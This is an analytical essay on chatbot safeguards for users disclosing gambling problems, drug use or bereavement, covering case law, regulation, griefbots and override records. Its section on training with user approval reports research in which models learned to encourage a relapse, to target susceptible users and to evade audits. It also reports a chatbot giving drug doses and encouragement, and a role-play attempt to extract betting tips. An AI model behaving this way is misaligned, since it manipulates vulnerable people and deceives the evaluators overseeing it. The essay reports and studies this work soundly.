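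A language model answers the newest request using the text of the conversation so far. A 20-word disclosure of an addiction makes up 10% of a 200-word conversation but 0.2% of a 10,000-word one. Models do not give every word equal weight, so the disclosure's influence may fall more or less steeply than these figures suggest. In a very long chat, the software may also drop or summarise the oldest messages to make room, and a summary of a month's football talk could easily omit one sentence about a relapse. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

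Detection software can have the same fault. On the running score described earlier, if "I've started betting again" scored 0.9 and later messages scored zero, the total would fall below the 0.7 threshold after two of those messages. That rate of decay may suit a bad mood, which passes, but an addiction persists when the user changes the subject.

The chatbot could instead offer to store the fact as a setting by asking, "Would you like me to stop discussing betting tips and casinos with you?" If the user agreed, the setting would apply to every later conversation. It should start at once but take a day or more to remove, so that the user couldn't cancel it during a craving. The choice should be the user's because the operator would be keeping a record of an addiction, and some people would rather risk seeing the tips than have that record kept. Like any safeguard of this kind, the setting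 wouldn't help someone who opened a second account.

### Drugs: refusal or harm reduction

The dispute over safeguards is harder to resolve for drugs than for gambling, because refusing to answer a question about drugs can leave a person in more danger. A gambler loses nothing they need when an AI refuses to recommend a casino.

Supporters of refusal point out that a chatbot cannot verify how strong a street pill is, what else the person has taken or their tolerance. Any dose it suggests is a guess, but the user may treat it as a prescription. A detailed answer can also look like permission, especially to a teenager.

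Supporters of harm reduction, which tries to make drug use less dangerous for people who are not about to stop, reply that a refusal seldom prevents anyone from taking the drug. The person may ask a stranger on a forum instead. Much of the advice that keeps drug users alive doesn't involve doses, such as not combining sedatives with alcohol or opioids, not using alone, keeping naloxone (a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses) within reach, and calling an ambulance if someone's breathing slows.

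Both sides can cite the case of Sam Nelson, a Californian who died of an overdose in May 2025, aged 19. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, reported in January 2026 on 18 months of his conversations with ChatGPT. Early on, he asked how much kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, to take. The chatbot refused and suggested he talk to a professional, and he replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose. In later conversations it gave him amounts and encouraged him. He told his mother about his drug use and she sought treatment for him, but soon afterwards she found him dead. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its models should respond to such questions with care.

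According to SFGate's account, ChatGPT failed by both standards. Its first reply to a young man who meant to take the drug omitted the warnings that a harm reduction worker would have given him. Its later replies went well beyond harm reduction by helping him pursue a stronger effect. The conversations don't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered differently.

The evidence on accuracy supports particular caution about drug doses. *HRIPBench* (Wang et al., 2025) tested language models on 2,160 questions about safe limits, quantities and the risks of combining drugs. Even the leading models of the time struggled to give accurate answers, and some of their errors were dangerous. Newer models have probably improved, but *K-Bench*'s favourable results concern how they handle a long conversation, and a model can do that well while still being wrong about how two drugs interact.

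A sensible limit would allow a chatbot to warn freely about drugs, including particular combinations, but not to recommend an amount or help anyone get a stronger effect. But "less than you took last time" is also advice about an amount, and it could save someone whose tolerance has fallen after a month without the drug. Drug workers and toxicologists would have to write the exceptions, and the chatbot would need to keep to them even after repeated requests.

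### Training a model on users' approval

ChatGPT's shift from refusing to encouraging resembles behavior that researchers had deliberately produced a few months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the approval of simulated users. Developers find approval attractive as a training signal because users can give it by pressing a thumbs-up button, so the company doesn't have to pay an expert to judge the reply.

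In one of the settings, simulated users talked to a chatbot as they would to a therapist. Some approved of replies that endorsed what they already wanted to do, including going back to a drug, and the model learned to give such replies. The "small hit of meth" that Illinois officials cited when they announced their ban came from this experiment. Researchers had trained the model in order to see what would go wrong, and no company had offered it to patients.

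The result was more troubling when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. The model learned to identify these users from what they said about themselves and to indulge only them. It behaved properly with the other 98%, who would have disapproved of being indulged. If an auditor tested such a model on 1,000 typical users, about 20 would be susceptible. The model could give all 20 terrible advice, and 98% of its replies could still look fine.

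The researchers tried two remedies, mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using a second model to remove harmful examples. Each helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity mostly missed the problem.

These were small models, and the simulated users' approval was a crude signal. A commercial developer combines many signals, and real people who relapse may turn against a chatbot that encouraged them. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The incident shows that user approval can distort a real product, but not that any commercial chatbot has learned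 to single out people with addictions. Finding that out would require tests with users who mention an addiction.

### Gabi, a chatbot with therapists behind it

An operator can avoid some of these problems by building a chatbot for one purpose and having clinicians read what it writes. The Statewide Gambling Therapy Service in South Australia and Flinders University did this with Gabi, a chatbot for people whose gambling is becoming risky. Weragoda writes in *Gabi*, the project's final report from February 2026, that only 5% to 10% of people with gambling problems seek professional treatment, and that many others are put off by shame or believe they can manage alone.

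Two of the service's therapists wrote outlines for the conversations. The team tested the chatbot with gamblers and counsellors in ten design sessions, and asked psychiatrists and nurses from outside the project to rate its replies to people in distress. Once the chatbot was in use, a therapist checked the conversations every weekday morning. At night and at weekends, Gabi offered guided self-help and the number of a 24-hour gambling helpline.

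The team advertised on social media in March and April 2025 and enrolled 31 people, 29 of them men. Participants could use Gabi as much or as little as they liked for 28 days. Therapists followed up with two participants who had expressed distress, and neither needed further help. Gabi referred two people to the therapy service. One completed a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits behind a problem, and the other preferred to keep talking to the chatbot. The rest turned down offers of a human therapist.

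Some participants tested Gabi by asking how to get more from their bets. One set up an imaginary scenario in which Gabi had to choose a number and a colour, then asked which square to bet on. Gabi complimented his imagination and declined. General assistants have failed on much plainer requests, but they also have to serve millions of people who bet without problems. Gabi has a single purpose, so it can refuse every betting question and still serve its intended users.

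Weragoda describes the trial as evidence that Gabi is viable and safe. The claim that it is viable seems fair, but a month with no critical incidents among 31 people is compatible with a true incident rate of about 9%. The participants were also mostly at the milder end of problem gambling, and half of the 27 who reported their spending spent A$50 a week or less. The trial had no comparison group and did not test whether Gabi reduces gambling, though one participant said he was "definitely gambling less". A planned randomised trial will compare standard therapy plus Gabi with standard therapy alone.

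The project also presents Gabi as an anonymous, confidential way to ask for help, although therapists and researchers can read every conversation. The participants consented to this monitoring, which is the best part of the design. A public version would have to explain the monitoring just as clearly, which might deter people attracted by the anonymity. The team can read 31 people's chats in a morning, but one with, say, 31,000 users would need more therapists.

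### The Gambling Commission's rules

Britain already requires gambling companies to watch for harm and act on it. The Gambling Commission's rule *3.4.3* is a condition of most online gambling licences, so a company that breaks it can be fined or lose its licence. From the day an account opens, companies must monitor at least seven kinds of indicator, including spending, time spent gambling and what customers say when they get in touch. When they find strong indicators of harm, they must stop marketing to the customer and block them from taking up new bonuses.

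A bookmaker's compliance team would recognise the insurer's customer. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) includes an example of a customer who mentions in a chat that a recent bereavement is affecting their gambling. Under the guidance, the company should review the account for other signs, monitor it closely, make sure suitable limits are in place and, if the concern is serious, close the account. The guidance also describes a company that kept offering bonuses to a customer who had said they were bereaved and struggling.

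The rule on automated decisions requires less human review than its wording suggests. Companies must use automated processes to act on strong indicators, and the licence condition says they "must manually review their operation in each individual customer's case". But the guidance, in a version printed in May 2026, says a substantive manual review is needed only if the customer contests the decision, though it expects a member of staff to consider what should follow an emergency block. A person may therefore never properly review the case of a customer who accepts a lesser restriction without complaint.

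Relying on complaints also catches only one kind of mistake. Customers will probably object if the software wrongly blocks them, but they are unlikely to complain if it wrongly ignores them and they keep receiving bonuses.

Another provision guards against that second mistake, and chatbot operators could copy it. A gambling company must intervene with a share of its customers at least as high as the rate of problem gambling for the products it sells. Suppose surveys found that 10% of the people who discuss betting with a chatbot have a gambling problem, but its software flagged only 1% of the whole group. The software would be missing at least nine in ten of those with a problem, and a regulator could work that out without reading any conversations. An operator would find it hard to explain falling far below the minimum, though meeting it would not prove that the software had flagged the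 right people.

The guidance also arranges a company's responses by strength. Most of them have a counterpart in a general assistant:

| Strength | Gambling company | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Encourage the use of spending limits | Mention blocking software once |
| Medium | Phone the customer; point to support | Ask about the gambling; offer a helpline |
| Medium-strong | Require a limit; show fewer products | Stop giving tips and odds |
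| Strong | Stop marketing and new bonuses; impose a break | Name no gambling sites in any conversation |
| Very strong | Close the account | None |

The last step does not carry over from betting accounts to general assistants. Losing access to either can remove a source of harm for a gambler, but losing the assistant also removes whatever help it was giving.

The companies define what counts as a strong indicator, which gives them an incentive to set a high threshold. The rules also bind only licensed gambling companies. They still reach most people in the Commission's study of illegal sites, because 91% also used licensed operators. But a customer whom a bookmaker blocks can ask a chatbot where else to gamble, and no equivalent condition applies to the company that runs the chatbot.

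### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the gap with matched conversations. They would give a chatbot 200 ordinary-looking requests, half about gambling and half about drugs, each in four versions: with no mention of an addiction, with a disclosure just before the request, with the disclosure 50 messages earlier, and with the disclosure in a previous conversation. Repeating each version ten times, as Prem and Kshirsagar did, would produce 8,000 replies per chatbot. Addiction clinicians and people in recovery would grade the replies without knowing which version each came from.

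If a chatbot named casinos as often after a user disclosed a gambling problem as it did without the disclosure, its safeguards would not usefully extend to gambling. If it avoided naming them just after the disclosure but named them 50 messages later, the developer would need a stored setting more than a better classifier. The researchers should also test harmless requests, such as a mother asking which sites to block on her son's phone, because otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss gambling at all.

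Gambling payments appear in bank records, which makes the effect of a safeguard easier to measure. Researchers could recruit people who want to cut down, get their consent to share payment data, and randomly give half of them an assistant with a lasting block on gambling content. The other half would use the same assistant without the block. After six months, the researchers would compare how much each group had paid to gambling sites, licensed and unlicensed. If the amounts were about the same, users were probably finding the sites elsewhere, and effort would be better spent on banks' own blocks on gambling payments.

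For drugs, a trial could run through services that already work with people who use them. Half the participants would have an assistant that refused questions about drug use and gave a helpline number, and half would have one that gave warnings but no dosing advice. Both groups could contact the services' staff. The researchers would count overdoses, how often people used drugs alone, and how many entered treatment. Fewer overdoses in the second group, with no fall in treatment, would make blanket refusal very hard to defend. If the second group took more drugs or overdosed more often, developers would have good reason to keep the refusals and focus on getting people to staff.

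## What bereaved people need from a chatbot

Bereaved people seldom ask a chatbot for something harmful, as a gambler does when asking for an unlicensed casino. They ask how to close an account, or they want to talk about the person who died, and refusing either request rarely protects anyone. This makes it hard to justify including grief in a ban on chatbots discussing sensitive subjects.

Most grief eases with time and needs no treatment. The exception is prolonged grief disorder, an intense and persistent yearning for the dead person, with other symptoms severe enough to disrupt daily life. A diagnosis requires at least six months of symptoms under the World Health Organization's manual, and at least a year since the death for adults under the American Psychiatric Association's. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026)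 cites research in which about 9.8% of people developed the disorder after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural one, such as an accident or suicide.

The insurer's customer therefore needs a correct answer about the policy and may want comfort. If the mother died of natural causes, the customer also has roughly a one in ten chance of developing a disorder that nobody could identify in the first months.

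### Practical help from banks and other firms

For *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked seven banks and building societies how they handled bereavement and power of attorney (the legal authority to manage someone else's affairs). Most had dedicated bereavement teams, and one offered video calls with a specialist. Some used AI to analyse what customers said and highlight signs of vulnerability that staff had missed. Some also held forums where staff could agree to resolve a complex case in a way that a strict reading of company policy would not allow.

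The FCA also found customers repeating the same information to different employees. Firms' systems "lost" some cases, which delayed or ended them. Some staff did not acknowledge that a customer was obviously upset, and others did not know what to do when somebody needed money urgently. Some people went for long periods without access to money for essential bills.

A chatbot could fix some of this by taking the details once and telling the family how far the case has got. But several firms told the FCA that separate customer databases made cases hard to track, and a chatbot connected to only one of them could tell the family that everything was settled when half the accounts were still open. Staff should handle requests to release frozen money, because whoever decides has to weigh the risk of fraud against an unpaid gas bill and have the authority to make an exception. The FCA's cases show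 that customers passed to staff don't always get sympathy.

Other parts of the industry have similar problems. In May 2026 the FCA cited research in which only 47% of bereaved customers felt they had received the support they needed from financial firms. The FCA also reviewed investment firms and found confusing communications, delays and gaps in support (*Bereaved families need support, not a battle with paperwork*, 2026). Some firms kept collecting fees for advice after the customer had died, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies failings in bereavement services* (2026). The FCA sent its survey for the review to only 12 firms, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA bereavement survey sent to just 12 firms* (2026).

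The industry blames much of the delay on probate, the legal process that gives someone authority over a dead person's estate. Professional Adviser's *Probate and legal stage revealed as main source of delay* (2026) reports that a trade body's survey of 25 firms found the probate and legal stage to be the main cause. Firms have an interest in blaming probate, though they may well be right. A chatbot cannot speed up probate, but it can tell a family on the first day which accounts need it. Firms can also stop charging dead customers for advice without using AI.

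### What customers ask for

The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, 59% of whom met at least one of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability. Easier access to a person was the improvement vulnerable customers requested most often, chosen by 39% of them and 28% of everyone else.

People going through adverse life events had the most trouble. Of them, 26.5% had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool did not work for them, compared with 5% of people with no driver of vulnerability. The group also includes people who had lost a job or fallen ill, so the figure for bereaved people alone could be higher or lower. The share also rose with the number of drivers, from 18% among people with two, as the insurer's customer already has, to 37% among those with three.

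In one survey, only 28% of vulnerable chatbot users said that chatbots made banking harder, but one respondent wrote, "My circumstances weren't in its repertoire so I was in a loop." The survey supports giving users of every chatbot a way to reach a person more than it supports removing chatbots from banking.

A death should be one of the easier things for a chatbot to detect, because it is usually why the customer got in touch. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a test by the charity Money and Mental Health in which a customer mentioned a mental health problem and a bank's chatbot passed them to an employee within about a minute. Stevens suspects that the "AI" behind a similar service praised by the FCA is keyword recognition or another technique that call centres have used for over a decade. Such a technique would be good enough to detect "my mum died",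 but much less useful for finding out how the customer is coping, which people may hide. Scottish Financial News' *FCA puts investment firms’ bereavement support under the microscope* lists embarrassment and fear of a worse deal among the reasons customers keep quiet.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a chatbot and a bereaved customer was about a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family.

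Air Canada's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement rate if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). This was wrong, because under the policy on the bereavement travel page that the reply linked to, customers could not request the rate after the journey.

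Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply for it. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars, asked for the refund on November 17, and exchanged emails with the company for months. In February 2023 another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

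Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

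Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02 ($650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees). The decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been $20 higher.

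The chatbot's reply was polite, and nobody complained about its manner. A warmer reply with the same mistake would have cost Moffatt just as much. A ban on AI therapy would not have prevented the mistake, nor would a ban on advice, because a fare policy is general information. A ban on selling would probably not have prevented it either, although the mistake did lead to a sale. Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have flown at short notice at the full price.

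A company could prevent most such errors by listing the questions bereaved customers ask and having the staff who apply the policy approve the answers. It could then retest the chatbot with these questions whenever the policy or the software changed. Air Canada learned of its error from a customer who had kept a screenshot, which few people would think to do on the day of a death.

The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the sum was tiny. But its reasoning applies just as well to an insurer whose chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a claim.

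### Comfort from an ordinary chatbot

A bereaved person who cannot sleep may simply want to talk. Software is available at any hour and costs less than therapy, which Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues (2026) list as advantages of grief technology in general. The person can also keep returning to the subject without tiring a listener. One woman interviewed for *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) had told a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward.

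Bereaved people might talk to a chatbot instead of friends who would have been better company after an awkward start. The chatbot can reduce that risk by asking who else knew the person who died, or by helping the user write to a cousin who might also want to talk. Barring chatbots from discussing bereavement would be a drastic remedy, because listening to someone describe their grandfather doesn't require a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

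### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some chatbots, often called griefbots or deadbots, speak as the person who died. The user supplies old messages, voice recordings or just a description, and a language model writes new replies in that person's manner. Companies such as Project December sell this as a service, but a user can also ask a general assistant to do it. Of the 26 people in China whom Li and Lan interviewed, 20 had used a general assistant, most often Doubao, so a law that covered only specialist companies would have missed most of them.

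All 26 had used an imitation for at least a month, and most reported relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the imitation, she said, "It felt like she was forgiving me", though she knew it was not real. Another called the chatbot a crutch. Several users worried about becoming dependent, and the software's mistakes sometimes broke the illusion.

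Users also shaped how the chatbot portrayed the person who had died, by leaving out family secrets and correcting replies that sounded wrong. One woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that.

A woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot that imitated her grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman, then a girl, had refused her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had made it up. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) links her experience to a November 2026 paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, who calls the problem "mnemonic distortion".

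Relatives misremember things too, but another relative can usually correct them. The imitation described the invented scarf in the grandmother's manner, and nobody else could say what had happened. Developers could address this by barring the imitation from describing past events that the user has not mentioned. When shown the photograph, it could ask, "What do you remember about that day?"

Such a rule might take away little that users value. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people each talk to two chatbot versions of someone they had lost, one speaking as the dead person and the other about them, for about 20 minutes each. Participants cared more about tone than facts. An unfamiliar greeting ruined the illusion for a man talking to a chatbot imitating his stepfather, even though it had his background right.

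According to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, all 16 participants said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared what it would do to grieving relatives. The university also says everyone preferred the version that spoke as the dead person, but the paper reports that one woman found it "almost too real" and preferred the version that spoke about the dead person. This second version created little distance anyway, because participants often started addressing the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa".

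These were single supervised sessions. A researcher read each of the model's replies before sending it, and only two participants had lost the person less than a year before. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about people who use an imitation alone every night in the month after a funeral. Li and Lan's participants used imitations for much longer, but the researchers recruited them on social media where people discuss digital mourning. Anyone who had tried an imitation and hated it within a week was ineligible.

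People outside these studies are more doubtful. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use such a chatbot after losing a partner. Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public in Guangdong, who thought the comfort and the danger both came from the sense that the dead person was still there.

The best argument for letting a chatbot imitate a dead person comes from therapy. Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist, sometimes asks a patient to imagine the dead person sitting beside them, healed of their pain and ready to talk. He told Scientific American that an AI imitation might have a similar effect. Neimeyer also worked on a 2023 study of ten mourners who used chatbots, five of whom talked to an imitation of the person they had lost. Undark reports that most of the ten stopped within a year, which suggests that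 some people use these tools only to get through the worst period.

There is no good evidence that chatbots that imitate the dead reduce grief. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, found reductions in grief and depression, but it also covered online therapy and support groups, which may account for the benefit.

If the insurer's customer asked ChatGPT to speak as their mother and say what she thought about the betting, a stern reply might work better than any helpline number. But it would attribute words to her that she never said. ChatGPT could instead ask, "What would she have said?" This is closer to Neimeyer's exercise and lets the customer, who knew her, answer.

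### Consent, retirement and advertising

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes three invented services to show what could go wrong. In one, a woman cooking her grandmother's carbonara calls a chatbot that imitates her grandmother, and it advises her to order the dish from a delivery company. In another, a dying man secretly prepays for 20 years of an imitation of himself. His daughter finds the conversations exhausting, his son never wanted them, and the company refuses to switch the imitation off.

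The researchers propose several safeguards:

- Consent should come from both the person imitated and the person who will talk to the imitation.
- Providers should have a respectful way to retire an imitation, on request or after a long period without use.
- Only adults should have access.
- Providers should explain the risks before the first conversation.

Consent from the dead is the hardest of these to obtain. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska accept that companies could not easily verify it, so they reject a ban on imitating relatives without consent. They suggest that the service ask users questions, such as whether they ever talked with the person about how he or she wanted to be remembered. Such questions may make thoughtful users pause, but anyone determined to go ahead still can. Consent from the living is much easier to enforce, because a company can contact only people who have signed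 up.

They also criticise advertising through an imitation as a breach of the dead person's dignity, although they leave it out of their closing recommendations. Such advertising should be banned outright, because it fails the earlier test for acceptable persuasion and exploits the authority of someone the user loved. The ban should also cover the provider's own subscription, so that imitations are never used to ask mourners to renew. Polskie Radio (2025) reported that Hollanek still described the industry as largely unregulated in November 2025.

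### Recognising prolonged grief

A chatbot can look for people at higher risk simply by asking how the person they lost died. If the figures cited by Lu and colleagues are right, 49% of those bereaved by an accident, suicide or violence will develop prolonged grief disorder, so a chatbot could reasonably offer all of them specialist support. That figure may be too high if researchers recruited people already seeking help.

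A rule based on the cause of death would still miss most cases of the disorder, because most deaths are natural. If 950 of every 1,000 bereaved people lost someone to a natural death and 50 to an unnatural one, about 93 of the first group and 25 of the second would develop the disorder. The rule would miss the 93, which is nearly four in five cases.

Time is the other clue. A companion app that has talked to someone since the funeral could ask, after six months and again after a year, whether they are managing to work, sleep and see other people, and suggest a doctor if they are not. It could also watch for the warning signs Li and Lan list, such as having difficulty disengaging from the imitation and persistently avoiding the reality of the loss. An insurer that deals with the customer for six weeks cannot do any of this and should not try, because treating every new widow as a possible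 patient would mostly annoy people whose grief was normal.

### Dividing the work

| Task | Who should do it | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a claim, list the documents, report progress | A chatbot with tested answers | It makes more errors than staff on the same questions |
| Release urgent funds, settle unusual cases | Staff with authority to make exceptions | Software matches specialists' decisions without more fraud or hardship |
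| Listen | A chatbot, if the person wants one | Users see less of other people or recover more slowly |
| Imitate the dead | A chatbot, only for adults who seek it out | A trial finds lasting harm, or enough benefit to offer it as treatment |
| Diagnose and treat prolonged grief | Clinicians | Trials show that supervised software does as well |
| Offer products nobody asked for | Nobody, while the estate is being settled and for some months after | Bereaved buyers regret these purchases no more than other customers do |

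Firms could test the last row with data they already hold by comparing how often customers cancel or complain about products bought one, three, six and twelve months after a death. If cancellations and complaints are much rarer for products bought after three months, the bar on unsolicited offers could end at that point.

A bank could test the first row by randomly assigning bereaved customers to start with either a chatbot or a member of staff, with the option to reach a person in both cases. It should measure how long families wait for their money, how often they have to repeat themselves, and how many answers were wrong. Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute, since Moffatt had no reason to be dissatisfied until the airline refused the refund.

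Chatbots that imitate a dead relative need a longer trial. Researchers could randomly assign adults whose relative died at least six months earlier to spend eight weeks talking to an imitation, talking to a chatbot that only listens, or writing down memories. Clinicians would assess them for prolonged grief disorder a year later. With about 690 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the disorder from 10% to 15%. The researchers should also collect true family stories from other relatives at the start, then check at the end how many of the software's invented events participants remember as real.

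## Can records of overrides make operators answerable?

Suppose the insurer bans its chatbot and its marketing team from offering products to anyone who mentions a recent death. The customer gets an email about an investment product three weeks after writing about the policy, the death and the betting. An employee may have lifted the ban, a manager may have changed a threshold, or the software may have failed. If the insurer kept no record, neither the customer nor a regulator can find out which of these happened.

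A company is answerable when somebody outside it can establish what it decided and make it face the consequences. A record can help only with the first. None of the laws described below clearly requires operators to record why someone overrode a flag, so the record set out here is a proposal.

### What to write down

The entries below are invented. They follow the customer's message from Sunday night to the complaint.

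| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Message: Sunday, June 14, 2026, 23:40. Decision: Monday, 08:52 | How long the customer waited |
| Versions | Chat model 4.2, detector 7, bereavement and gambling rule 12 | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| Flags and scores | Bereavement 0.96, gambling 0.81, threshold 0.70 | How confident the software was |
| Action called for | Offer a call from the bereavement team, mention a gambling helpline, make no unrequested offers | What the insurer's own rule required |
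| Action taken | Sent the claim form, moved the chat to the ordinary queue, removed the bar on offers | What the customer got |
| Who overrode it | Reviewer 118, who saw one message and took 14 seconds | Whether anyone could have considered the case |
| Reason | "Passing remark", chosen from a list | Whether the reason fits the flags |
| Outcome | Investment email July 6, complaint July 8, claim paid July 10 | Whether the override did harm |

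An investigator could infer from this that the reviewer probably meant to dismiss only the gambling flag, because "passing remark" might describe the betting but cannot describe the death, which is why the customer got in touch. A single "dismiss" button cleared both flags and lifted the bar on offers, so the insurer should fix the button before it disciplines the reviewer.

The version numbers would have helped with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, because the charity and its supplier disagreed about who had approved a new feature. The outcome is the easiest field to neglect, because staff have to fill it in weeks later. Automatic reminders got the Sona clinicians to complete all their records, so the paperwork is feasible for a few hundred cases, though it may not be for millions.

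Threshold changes need a separate log, since they affect many people without appearing in anyone's conversation. In the earlier example, moving from the middle threshold to the stricter one removed 9,286 flags a week per million users, 300 of them correct. An employee would have to dismiss each of those conversations individually to have the same effect. The log should record the old and new thresholds, the manager who approved the change, and an estimate of how many people at risk the software will now miss.

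When a customer turns down help, the insurer should record only that the customer declined, without asking for a reason. It should also keep these refusals out of its figures for staff overrides. Otherwise, it could make its reviewers look careful by counting each refusal as a considered decision by staff.

### California's count of referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*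 (2025) notes that the act does not define that phrase.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year. The office will post the data online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

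The insurer's chatbot would be exempt because the act excludes software used only for customer service. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the act's definition probably includes some general assistants, since it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it. But even a covered operator only has to count referrals to crisis services, so the figures would leave out an ordinary conversation about grief or gambling.

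According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits of compliance, with a published summary of the results. The final act requires neither the counts nor the audits.

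The technology trade group TechNet and its allies had opposed the reports and audits, arguing that they would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). The objection is reasonable for audits, which require outside staff, but much weaker for a count of detections, because any operator whose software flags suicidal messages can have it count them. The state's public health department expected to handle the reports with its existing staff.

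A count of referrals is easy to misread. An operator that reports 10,000 may have referred most of 12,000 people at risk or a tenth of 100,000. The total may fall because fewer users are in danger or because the detector has got worse. The draft's count of detections would have helped a little. An operator with 12,000 detections and 10,000 referrals would have had to explain the other 2,000, which would include its overrides and failures. The count would still have left out people at risk whom the software failed to detect.

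False alarms also distort the total. In the earlier example, software flagged 51,380 people in a million at the looser threshold and 2,049 at the stricter one. If every flag produced one referral, an operator using the looser threshold would report 25 times as many referrals as one using the stricter threshold, but would have reached only 39% more people who were truly at risk.

Repetition also inflates the count, because the act counts notifications, not people. If each repetition counts as a notification, the most persistent chatbot in the study by Nepal and colleagues could add nearly ten times as many to the count as one that stopped after the first refusal. Adam Raine's conversations would, by OpenAI's account, have added more than 100 notifications to a total meant to reassure the public.

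### Other states, and audits in California

Twelve American states now have companion-chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help, but reporting duties vary much more between states.

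| Law | In force | What operators must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | No reporting section |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Yearly referral count and protocols, to a state office from July 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Yearly referral count and protocol, on a public website by December 31 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Previous year's referral count and protocol, on the website and in the app |

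The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The attorney general will have to find violations without annual figures. A second New York law, signed in October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that penalties could include the destruction of data. That data might include override records, so lawyers who seek this penalty should copy those records first.

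Oregon, Colorado and Georgia also require a further response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must use clinical best practices to decide what "additional intervention" to give a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, but the state does not define the phrase (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). An operator could satisfy the reporting rule with a single total that combines first and repeat referrals. Nobody outside the company would then know whether the additional intervention ever took place. An override record would show each time it should have happened and did not.

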